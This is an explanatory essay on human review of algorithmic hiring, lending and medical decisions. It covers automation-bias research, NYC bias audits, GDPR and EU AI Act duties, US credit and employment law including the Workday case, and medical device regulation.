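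Others accept the evidence but think the failures can be avoided. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can work if the reviewer has enough power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The trade-credit lenders met at least some of those conditions, while the online résumé screeners had four minutes and no information beyond the file.

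The institutional review Green proposes can become as much of a formality as individual review. The proposal is also written for governments, and a private bank has no obvious equivalent of public approval. But the demand for evidence applies to banks and employers too. An organisation that relies on reviewers to make a system safe should be able to fill in the two-by-two table for those reviewers.

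### What improves review

A common suggestion is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the system's advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind, which force people to think before accepting an answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The method did not solve the problem in the radiology study, where 35 of the radiologists gave their own assessment first. When the researchers pooled these radiologists' results with those of 33 others who read each case both with and without AI, the advice still hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

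If reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's advice, an organisation can check, once the truth is known, whether the advice changed their minds for better or worse. This takes extra time, so the organisation could ask for it in a random sample of cases.

Showing reviewers how uncertain the system is can help if the signal separates good advice from bad. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4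 to 13.9.

The trial tested the general figure and the ratings together, so it does not show which one helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may recognise those more easily than errors they would make themselves, since Kim and colleagues found that language models often give the same wrong answer. In the radiology experiment, the AI's probabilities already showed when its estimates were uncertain, and those were the cases in which it did harm. A hospital might do better to withhold an uncertain estimate than to display it with a warning.

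Explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI explained its advice, but that average combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. An explanation is therefore most likely to help when it makes checking quicker, for instance by pointing to the line of a résumé that shows a missing licence. A fluent paragraph about a candidate's "strong fit" gives the reviewer nothing to check, and Roy and colleagues found that a language model's stated reasons can contradict its decision.

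An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by planting test cases. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. An employer could invent an applicant who clearly meets every requirement, mark the applicant as rejected by the system, and count how many recruiters object. The method suits hiring especially well because employers rarely learn which real recommendations were wrong.

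About 100 planted cases are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. If one file in 50 is planted, a recruiter would have to review 5,000 files to see that many, so most employers would have to pool results across recruiters. The planted errors also need to resemble the system's real ones. A recruiter who spots every accountant without a degree may still miss a qualified applicant whose résumé the software garbled. The evidence that planted cases can measure how well people review is much stronger than the evidence that they improve it.

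Reviewers also need time and permission to disagree. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. A recruiter with a minute per résumé, or a loan officer who must justify every override but never an approval, has strong reasons to agree with the system.

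The hiring managers show the risk of giving people authority without checking how they use it. An employer can record the reason for each override and later compare how the resulting hires turned out for each manager. It can then give more freedom to managers whose overrides do well. Hoffman and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel, which finds that under some conditions a firm does best to cap the number of overrides each manager may make. A cap makes managers save their overrides for the applicants they are surest about.

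## Legal duties to audit, explain and review, and how they have worked

Employers that plant test cases or track their managers' overrides do so by choice. Lawmakers have mostly imposed duties to publish an audit, give reasons to a person who is refused, or provide a reviewer who can change the decision instead. Some apply before an organisation uses a system, and others only after it has refused someone. Outside medicine, few of these duties require evidence that the system's judgments are correct.

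### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must obtain an audit every year, publish a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

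New York City's AI hiring law applies only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet that test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets the test. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one would have to audit it.

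The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, this means dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. An invented example:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 |
| Advanced | 100 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 |

American enforcement agencies use the usual warning level of 0.80, known as the "four-fifths rule", as a rule of thumb, but it is not the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.30 would have complied with the law.

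When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which means the audit shows no difference. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the median test cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which carries out such audits.

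### Why an impact ratio tests neither validity nor calibration

The ratio compares how often groups pass without accounting for who was qualified, so it cannot measure validity. A screener that chose applicants at random would get a good result, as it would in most audits that use invented applications.

The impact ratio cannot detect poor calibration either. If a vendor doubled every score, the same people would still be above the median and no ratio would change. A score that means the same thing for every group can also produce a low ratio. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, a flagged person had a 60% chance of default in either group, but the lender approved 700 people in the first group and 900 in the second because more people in the first would default. The resulting impact ratio is 0.78.

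American employment law treats such a gap as the start of an inquiry. If applicants show that a practice has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms a protected group whatever the employer intended, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. Employers often defend a test with a study of how well it predicts job performance, so validity matters, but only once someone sues. Local Law 144 requires the gap to be calculated, but doesn't require employers to justify the practice or consider alternatives.

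### What employers published and what the city checked

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided their tool fell outside the law's definition, and outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

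In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. In an earlier set of 13 reports, 96% of the ratios were above 0.80. The two figures are compatible because a report in the earlier set contained about 30 ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about 70% of such reports will contain at least one low ratio.

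A small group can also easily get a low ratio by chance. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, a group of 40 will still have a ratio below 0.80 about 8% of the time. The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, where the groups are smaller than in comparisons of men with women.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and another x applicants gave no answer. If all x might belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between

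s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

If 50 more people had applied in the example without stating their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%, and their impact ratio from 0.72 to 1.12. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.80, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same make-up as the others.

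Some of the audits could not have revealed bias. Test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real applicants, was used in 16% of the reports. One auditor gave imaginary candidates random scores, which produces ratios near 1.00 whatever the tool does. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other employers, who may use different cutoffs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process, in which other steps can also exclude people.

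The auditors Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to run these bias audits. The problems they report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) include unreliable data and gaps in the demographic categories.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 in the same set. The department accepted most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, another firm that performs the audits, advise employers in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* to prepare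 for stronger enforcement. Job seekers cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the city.

### Europe: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

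The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap. If a credit agency produced a score and a bank refused people because of it, the agency could argue that it had decided nothing, and the bank could argue that its staff had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of the gap in December 2023, in a case against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants might otherwise get no explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

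A lender's own records can help show how strongly it relies on a score. If its officers depart from the score in only one case in 100, their signatures on decisions are poor evidence that they used their own judgment. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court similarly found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to remove drivers was little more than symbolic.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to learn, in understandable terms, how Dun & Bradstreet had used their personal data to reach the result. The company might satisfy this duty by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, but sending a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret,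 it has to show it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

A hypothetical lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 25% could tell an applicant that their score was 28% and would have been 22% with one fewer missed payment. Anyone with access to the model can check that statement by running it again, which makes it more trustworthy than the reasons language models write for their own decisions. However, the score can be bad even when the explanation is accurate. The lender also chooses which change to mention, and may choose one the applicant cannot make.

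### The AI Act's duties and their postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses creditworthiness. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires developers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.
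- Article 26 covers organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell people that they use it in decisions about them.
- Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit scoring, but not ordinary private employers.
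- Article 86 entitles people who suffer a significant adverse decision to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even when a human took part, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

None of these articles requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. The trial in Pakistan of doctors trained to use AI suggests that training reviewers may not be enough to ensure they do. Developers of high-risk systems must test accuracy and examine their data for bias, but most developers of hiring and credit systems will certify their own work.

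These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices are still covered, from the later date.

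The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but a refused applicant probably can't use it before December 2027. The new regulation delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14, 26 and 27, while Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed.

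Many systems may remain exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. According to the preamble, a developer that has lawfully sold one unit before then can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, unless a public authority uses it, in which case the deadline is August 2030. How long these exemptions last may depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying language model as a significant change.

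The 2026 regulation also lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could prevent some gaps in the data like those that weakened New York's audits. However, deployers are not required to look for bias.

### American reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific main reasons. A lender can't simply tell applicants that their score was too low.

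The official commentary accepts a simple way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. With invented figures:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 40 | 60 | 20 |

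A lender might tell a rejected applicant that the main reasons were a short credit history and too much debt. Such reasons are easy to identify when a score is a sum of points. In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of debt may depend on income and payment history, so the lender has to choose a method of dividing the score between them. Two reasonable methods can produce different reasons. The applicant also doesn't learn how much less debt would have been enough for approval, though they might under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

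Rejected job applicants in the United States usually have no such right. In January 2026, two of them sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, arguing that its scores are a kind of consumer report. If they win, applicants could see and dispute their scores, much as borrowers can with a credit file.

Lenders' liability for unequal results has meanwhile narrowed. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed disparate-impact liability from it. Suppose a model that never sees race refuses Black applicants far more often than white ones, and an equally accurate model would halve the gap. Applicants could challenge the lender's choice of model under the old rule, but the new one requires them to show that the lender meant to discriminate, for example by deliberately using a proxy for race.

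Supporters of the change argue that the Act's text bans only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes lenders to manage their results by race. Opponents have sued to overturn it. They can point out that regulators accepted claims of unintentional discrimination for decades, and that intent is very hard to prove when nobody wrote the model's rules by hand. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants, which is an example of a harm that involves no intent.

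Other laws still cover part of the gap. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders can still face them. States can also act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college.

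### Whether a software vendor answers for screening

Local Law 144 applies to employers, most of which rent their tools from vendors. A case in California may decide whether vendors are liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, submitted more than 100 unsuccessful applications through the software company Workday's platform. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023.

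In July 2024 the court ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, an employment agency is liable if it refuses to refer people to employers for a prohibited reason, whereas an agent can be liable for carrying out an employer's own functions, such as hiring. In May 2025 the court allowed older applicants to receive notice of the age claim and join it. More than 15,000 have joined.

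Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. According to HR Dive, it cited two federal appeals courts that had taken that view. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, and on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also let claims under California law go ahead. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

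On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each employer switches on and configures the features itself, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

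Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who joined the case had probably been rejected many times and were unlikely to report success with either group of employers. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success at the same employers before and after those employers enabled a feature. According to Workday, the records in the case do not contain applicants' ages, so nobody can yet use them to run this test.

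Workday has results from its own bias tests, but on 1 June the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them. Such protection may encourage companies to test more candidly, since opponents can't use the results. But after more than three years of litigation, the public still doesn't know whether the software disadvantages older applicants. The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

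Private cases like this have become more important because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against employment discrimination, stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints in 2025. In 2024, it had supported Mobley's argument that vendors can be liable.

### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions. It would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, drops those two duties. It keeps the duties to give notice, give reasons for an adverse decision, and let people correct errors and ask for human review.

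Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have confirmed that discrimination law covers automated systems and have required employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias and how good the tests were, which gives employers a reason to test.

From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make important decisions about them, including in hiring and lending. People will be able to ask how the system reached its result and, with some exceptions, opt out. A business won't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision.

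These privacy rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a ranked list without reading it would not meet these conditions. The rules don't require evidence that the reviewer notices errors, so a diligent reviewer who makes decisions worse would meet them.

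### Diagnostic software as a medical device

Medicine has the strictest checks before use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Congress exempted some decision-support tools in 2016, mainly those that let a clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation. A program that matches a patient's record to published guidelines may be exempt, but software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, is not.

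In practice, the line between software that needs FDA authorisation and software that doesn't has been uneven. Epic's original sepsis alert reached hundreds of hospitals without authorisation, but in April 2024 the agency authorised another company's sepsis tool as a device. Most AI devices enter the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which often requires no new trial on patients.

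In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. General chatbots mostly fall outside both systems, because regulation depends on what the maker says a product is for. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot may be using software that no medical regulator has examined.

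Regulators have approved a few systems to work without a clinician's review. In 2018 the FDA authorised the diabetic eye software described earlier, then called IDx-DR. Its maker had to show that it detected at least 85% of people with the disease and cleared at least 82.5% of those without it, and the software exceeded both targets in a study of 900 patients. It refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and passes the rest to a radiologist.

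Both approvals cover a narrow task, and a specialist sees the patients the software does not clear. The dangerous error is clearing a patient who has the disease, so the false negative rate is the most important figure to check. That rate may change when a clinic serves different patients or uses a different camera.

### Who checks, and with what power

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks, and when | Evidence | Power over the organisation | What the affected person can do |
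|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires, every year | Impact ratios | Fines, but not for a low ratio | Complain to the city |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authorities and courts, usually after a complaint | How the organisation reached the decision | Fines and court orders | Get an explanation, contest the decision, sue |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Mostly the developer before sale, then the deployer | Accuracy tests, documents and logs | Fines and removal from the market | Ask for an explanation, complain |
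| US credit law | The lender after a refusal, then regulators or courts | Main reasons for the refusal | Damages and penalties | Learn the reasons, correct errors, sue |
| US employment law | A court, after a rejection | Unequal results, then whether the practice is job-related | Damages and court orders | Sue |
| Medical device rules | A regulator or notified body, before sale | Performance in the intended use | Refusal or recall | Report harm, sue |

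Only the medical rules regularly require an outsider to judge a system's performance before it affects anyone. That review doesn't settle how well the system works in each hospital. Epic's alert, though outside the approval process, shows that a product's results can vary between hospitals. The medical rules also give patients no general right to an explanation. American borrowers who are refused credit learn more than most rejected job applicants, who may not even know that software scored them. Workday is using applicants' lack of knowledge in its defence. A duty to notify each applicant and keep a record would have largely removed the dispute over who was scored.

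### Whether strict duties are worth the cost

The best argument for strict duties is that organisations hold nearly all the evidence, which is also the reason already given for putting the burden of proof on them. They also have reasons not to look for more, since an employer that never tests its software has no embarrassing results to publish. *Null Compliance* calculates that a continuing violation of New York's law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. A weak duty to publish therefore gives employers a financial reason not to test.

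Critics reply that audits can make matters worse by offering false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool. Honest employers also take a risk, because publishing a low ratio can help someone sue them, and no federal rule protects them if they publish. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it, or only made it harder to monitor.

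Another objection is the cost of compliance, which is hardest on small firms. The EU said it postponed because compliance proved a heavier burden than expected. If rules on software are expensive to follow and rules on human judgment are light, some employers will go back to unstructured interviews, and no law makes them disclose how biased their recruiters are. In medicine, slow approval could delay patients' access to a tool that finds disease earlier.

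These objections are strong against duties that produce only paperwork, but less so when the duty produces evidence. Calculating an impact ratio from invented data costs money without protecting anyone. But a large lender already has the records it needs to check calibration by group, and a vendor that serves hundreds of employers can spread among them the cost of testing whether its tool picks the better of two candidates. Explanations and appeals cost little when few people ask for them, and they help even when an organisation is too small for a useful statistical audit. Lawmakers could reasonably require vendors and large users to carry out the more demanding tests, and require small employers to give notice, keep records and hear appeals.

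Several flaws in New York's law would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city keep all audits in one public place, preserve old ones when employers replace them, and require each audit to state the tool's version number. A regulator could then see whether an employer had stopped publishing audits after a year of poor results.
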